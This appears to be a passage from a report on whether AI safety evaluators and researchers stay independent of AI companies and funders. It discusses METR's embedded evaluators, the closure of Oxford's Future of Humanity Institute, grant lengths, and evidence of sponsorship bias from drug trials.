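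OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually make people wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it examines. This reduces the temptation to use an assessment to win a job at the company, but it does less to prevent bias from existing friendships.

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an independent inspection. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the collaboration progresses. Helping OpenAI debug a training run may make the model safer, but it cannot replace a report written for the public.

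### Whether access makes evaluators cautious

Critics argue that evaluators who need a company's permission will avoid offending it. Suppose an evaluator expects to write ten more reports with a company's help, and thinks publishing one blunt paragraph has a 5% chance of ending that help. On average, publishing the paragraph would mean half a report fewer. If milder wording would convey most of the same information, even an honest evaluator might choose it. After many such choices, the public would think better of the company than the evaluator does.

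In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

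Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but the rest still stands. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can punish the bank, and METR has no such power. Two and a half full-time evaluators at a company of more than 5,000 people can also investigate only a few questions thoroughly and cannot watch the whole company.

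METR partly concedes the point about caution in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected some judgement calls and unflattering claims, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell how much blunter the report would have been without those relationships.

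Evaluators can reply that they do publish disagreements. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and Anthropic agreed to revise its report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

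The May review is the best evidence against the charge that METR is cautious, because a company gains nothing from hearing that its safety argument is inadequate. The November estimate is weaker evidence. People worried about AI were alarmed that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, but investors might have liked the news, and Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later. Neither case shows what METR would do if it found something that might force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

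An evaluator without access to a company may criticize it freely but be wrong, so staying outside would not solve the problem. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration before it saw Anthropic's data. An evaluator can reduce the pressure by working with several companies, so that losing one would not end its work, and by agreeing in advance what it will disclose if a company restricts it.

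### How Oxford closed an institute that had donors

Organisations can also lose their independence to the institution that houses them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It became one of the first academic centres to study the dangers of advanced AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, promised it up to about £13 million.

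The institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to its closing statement, the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining employees' contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In his final report on the institute's history, Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, blamed a clash between a fast-moving institute and a slow, rule-bound university.

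Oxford never gave a detailed public explanation, so most of what is known comes from the institute's side. In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s became public, and the university condemned it. This may have hurt the institute's chances of survival, but it could not have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier.

Donors could not rescue the institute because a university signs the grant agreements, holds the money and employs the staff. Another £10 million would have gone to the same university that had stopped the hiring. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started inside the institute, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit and continued operating after the institute closed.

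### University, charity or temporary organisation

A safety group that wants to avoid the same fate can set up its own charity or become a focused research organisation. This is a full-time team that builds one tool, dataset or method over a fixed period, then closes or hands its work to someone else. The Lean FRO, for example, began in 2023 with a five-year plan to improve Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

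| | University institute | Standalone charity | Focused research organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can close it | The university, even if donors object | Its own board | Its board or parent organisation, and sometimes funders who release money in stages |
| Overheads | Often a percentage added to research costs | Its own accountants, lawyers and administrators | Similar to a charity's, unless a parent organisation shares the cost |
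| Lifespan | Potentially decades, though many staff have short contracts | As long as it can raise money | Usually about five to seven years |

Whether a research group is cheaper to run at a university or as its own charity depends on its size. Suppose a university adds 55% to research costs, while a small charity needs $250,000 a year for administration and a larger one needs $500,000. With a total annual budget of $600,000, a group would have about $387,000 for research at the university and $350,000 on its own. With $3 million, it would have about $1.9 million at the university and $2.5 million on its own. Many foundations refuse to pay a university's full rate, which makes the university option cheaper for them but leaves the university to cover the difference.

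A university can offer permanent posts, which let professors criticise an AI company without worrying about next year's salary or a future job there, and the other two cannot easily match that protection. The Future of Humanity Institute's researchers on fixed-term contracts did not have it, so a group considering a university should ask how many of its staff would get permanent posts. The group should also ask for a written right to take its grants elsewhere if the university closes it, and the donor would need to agree to this when making the grant.

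A charity that controls its own bank account can adopt a gift policy as strict as METR's, whereas a university may accept an AI company's money through another department. But the charity must keep raising money, which gives its funders influence whenever a grant ends. A focused research organisation that receives its whole budget at the start has less reason to please its funder because it does not expect a renewal. However, its staff know when their jobs will end, and by the final year many may be applying to the companies whose models they study.

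## How funding terms shape research

A funder's terms can affect which subjects researchers study, how long they persist with a risky idea and what they report. For example, researchers who know when their money will run out may choose different projects from those who don't. The best evidence comes from medicine, where economists can compare scientists and drug trials that differ mainly in who funded them. There is much less evidence about AI safety research.

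### Time to find out whether an idea works

A researcher has a safe project that produces one useful result a year. She also has a risky idea, which would take two years to test and produce nothing in the meantime. It has a 40% chance of working, in which case it would produce three results a year from then on. If it fails, she goes back to the safe project. The table shows how many results she can expect from each choice.

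| Guaranteed funding | Safe project | Risky idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 years | 10 | 14.4 |

The risky idea is the better choice only if the researcher has funding for more than four and a half years. If she pursued it on a two-year grant that the funder renews only for people with results, she would probably lose her job.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect among American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction. It usually renews their appointments at least once, even if their early work disappoints, and gives those it drops about two more years of support. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project.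 Applicants usually need preliminary results, and the grant is hard to renew if the project fails.

The three economists compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on government grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the investigators, then compared how each group's work changed. The Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. They moved further from the subjects of their earlier research.

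Howard Hughes investigators had more flops, which is important evidence that Howard Hughes did not simply pick people who were about to become more successful, since such people should have had fewer. But the economists could match scientists only on what they could observe, such as past publications and citations, and the selection committee may have noticed promise that was not yet visible in those records. Howard Hughes also gave its investigators more money, prestige and expert feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from patience. Everyone in the study was already an outstanding scientist, so a longer grant might do less for an average one.

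Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso avoided the selection problem in a laboratory experiment by assigning participants' terms at random. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could keep a fairly good strategy or search for a better one. Those paid only for profits in the second half searched more and were more likely to find the best location than those paid for profits throughout. The threat of early dismissal discouraged searching, but a promised payment on dismissal reduced this effect. The result supports the idea that the terms themselves matter, although running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from doing biology research.

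AI safety researchers can often test an idea faster than biologists can. If the researcher in the example needed six months instead of two years to find out whether the risky idea works, that idea would become the better choice with a little over 13 months of funding. That is still slightly longer than the one-year awards from AI Forge, the American government programme. Many experiments on existing models probably don't need funding that lasts nearly as long as a Howard Hughes appointment. Long commitments matter more for mathematical theory or for fully explaining how a model works, a goal that the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from.

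A long commitment encourages researchers to try projects that might fail only if the funder can't easily cancel it. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team a four-year programme and dissolved the team within a year. A researcher who expects to be cut off early will choose a project that is more likely to succeed, whatever the official end date. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives researchers a final period of support when it ends their funding. Other funders could copy this fairly cheaply, since they would pay for it only when they ended a grant.

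### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities publish. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety or reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

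Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias, such as studies of whether a model treats job applicants differently by race.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that appear once people use AI products. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the last two columns below divide each count by the group's total.

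| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and spam | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
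| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |

The share of papers on hallucinations and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, was twice as large at companies as at universities. The share on misinformation, which mostly harms other people, was about a third as large. The economics of spillovers predicts this pattern. But companies and universities devoted nearly equal shares to persuasion, flattery and addiction, the subject most likely to embarrass a company that sells a chatbot. The counts are very small, so a few more papers would change some of these comparisons.

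Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main danger and puts possible future catastrophes ahead of present harm. Someone who shares that philosophy might think the companies had chosen well. The alignment category used by Strauss and colleagues does not show whether they did, because it includes both training methods that make a chatbot more useful and research on much more capable systems.

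The comparison leaves out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, which often describe tests for persuasion and misuse. It doesn't cover nonprofits either, and it measures what companies publish rather than what they study. Three foundations paid for the work, including the Omidyar Network, which has its own interest in how technology affects society, so funding may have influenced this research too.

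People also choose employers that already do the work they like. An alignment researcher may join Anthropic because of its research, so the difference between companies and universities does not show that an employer's money changed anyone's mind. The economist Kyle Myers tested the effect of money more directly in a 2020 study of how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered funding for particular subjects. He found that it took a lot of money to persuade scientists to change subject even slightly. A grant programme may therefore change a field more by attracting people who already want to study its subject than by persuading others to switch.

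Changing topics may be cheaper in AI safety than in biology, where it may require new animals and equipment. A researcher who studies deception can often use the same models and software to study flattery. Access to data can be a greater obstacle than cost. A researcher studying whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier would want records of real conversations, which only the company holds.

### Whether research follows the money

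A 2026 genealogy of AI safety research lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. The events involve 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions. For many of these directions, the genealogy compares identifiable grants with the number of papers that used related phrases.

The genealogy's main finding is that money and research attention rarely moved together. Interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the genealogy found only about $1 million in grants for the subject. That was roughly 37 times as many papers as the average relationship between grants and papers would predict. Testing models for dangerous abilities had no identifiable grants before 2024, then received about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years. Funding for AI governance, the study of how society should control AI,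 rose ahead of publications, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

The interpretability figure is misleading because it leaves out most of the funders. Much of the early work took place at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose researchers received salaries, not grants. The genealogy lists venture capital but excludes it from this comparison. Adding only Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025 would have given interpretability slightly fewer papers than expected from its funding, instead of 37 times as many. Some of that $50 million was for products, so the adjusted figure is not reliable either. Since one investment can reverse the result, the comparison is weak evidence about whether researchers choose topics according to funding.

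The genealogy's other figures have similar problems. It identifies $764 million in grants from all funders over two decades, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. It counts some government promises as money researchers have already received, and assigns the whole budget of Canada's safety institute to testing. Its searches for papers can count the same paper under several directions and miss early work that used different terms. The number of events it lists is also a poor measure of activity, because its compiler searched recent years more thoroughly.

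Even perfect figures would not show whether a funder created interest in a subject or responded to interest that already existed. A grant may also take two years to produce a paper, so comparing money and papers in the same year would make a successful programme look like a failure. The genealogy is most useful as a list of what happened and when.

### Who pays for drug trials and what they report

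Medicine has much stronger evidence on reporting. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked well. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported that a product worked well, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

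Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could not tell whether sponsorship affected reports of harm, because only four papers addressed it and their combined estimate was consistent with either a large increase or a large decrease. Conclusions also matched results less often in company studies than in other studies, which suggests that some of the bias lay in how the researchers described their findings.

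Poor methods did not explain the difference. Company studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But a study can pass all these checks and still mislead if the company compares its drug with a weak alternative or doesn't publish a disappointing trial. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated tool for detecting such subtle biases.

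Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is sound. Suppose an AI company runs 20 careful safety tests and its model does well on 10. The company publishes all 10 good results and 4 of the 10 bad ones. An outsider who checks the 14 published tests will find nothing wrong, but will conclude that the model does well on 71% of the tests instead of 50%.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separated the sponsor's influence from the choice of drugs by comparing antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac, made by its competitor Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

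Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. Dose, trial length and patient type explained little of this difference. Most of it disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials, which suggests that it came mainly from companies choosing which results to publish.

The difference was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before starting it. Registration makes an unpublished trial easier to notice. Other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease, but Oostrom also found less bias among registered trials than among unregistered ones.

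*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that combined industry money with other funding. This does not mean that most of the favourable industry-funded trials were biased, because companies try to run large trials only on drugs they expect to work, and doctors may cite successful treatments more often. Trials that published their full plans favoured the sponsor about as often as those that did not.

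### Publication rules at AI companies

AI companies also decide which of their researchers' results to publish. The *Financial Times*, which reported on Google DeepMind's six-month delays, also reported that research there needed several approvals before publication (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025).

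Some of the researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than competitors', according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Oostrom found the same kind of selection in drug trials. But the researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company interested only in looking better than its rivals would have published. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the lab does not block papers about security vulnerabilities.

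Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Stricter publication rules may have contributed, but the laboratory was also moving from research towards building Gemini. The number of papers alone doesn't show whether managers suppressed results or researchers lacked time to run experiments.

Confidentiality agreements can restrict what researchers say as well as what they publish. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they could say. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, the researchers wanted more freedom to discuss AI's risks in public. A company has good reasons to protect its training methods and customers' data,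 but an agreement that also covers researchers' opinions about AI's dangers goes well beyond protecting that information.

Companies have sought similar control over outsiders. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Anthropic has no veto over the reports of METR's team inside the company, but a new evaluator has less bargaining power than METR.

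### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

Drug companies and AI companies both test the products they sell, which gives them a similar reason to publish selectively. But the size of the effect in medicine does not carry over to AI, because the companies' incentives differ. A drug company almost always wants its drug to look effective and safe. An AI company may gain from publishing an alarming result, because it shows that the model is powerful or that the company takes danger seriously. Nonprofits can also be biased. A group whose donors worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after discovering a new danger than after finding that an old one was exaggerated.

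The evidence is also less direct for research that does not test a product. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* warns that much less is known about industry's effect on basic science than on clinical trials. Work on how neural networks represent ideas is closer to basic science than to a clinical trial, and a company has less to gain from any particular answer.

Outsiders can check many AI results much more cheaply than medical ones. A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, while a broad comparison of AI agents costs about $40,000 for a single pass. If a company publishes a test of a publicly available model, a university group can repeat the test and may expose a misleading choice of questions. This should make false claims riskier for AI companies than for drug companies.

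But outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, and a company may replace a public model before anyone finishes checking it. In these cases, outsiders may have less to work with than Oostrom did, because she could find some unpublished drug trials in regulators' files and company reports, while no public authority holds a complete set of the tests that AI companies have run.

Registration is also less effective when experiments are quick and easy to run. A drug company cannot easily run a large trial in secret, because it needs hospitals and hundreds of patients, but an AI company can run a test overnight, see the result, and register only the tests it expects its model to pass. Registration would work better if an outside evaluator chose the tests, just as factories in the Gujarat experiment no longer chose their own auditors, and if the company agreed in advance to publish every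 result.
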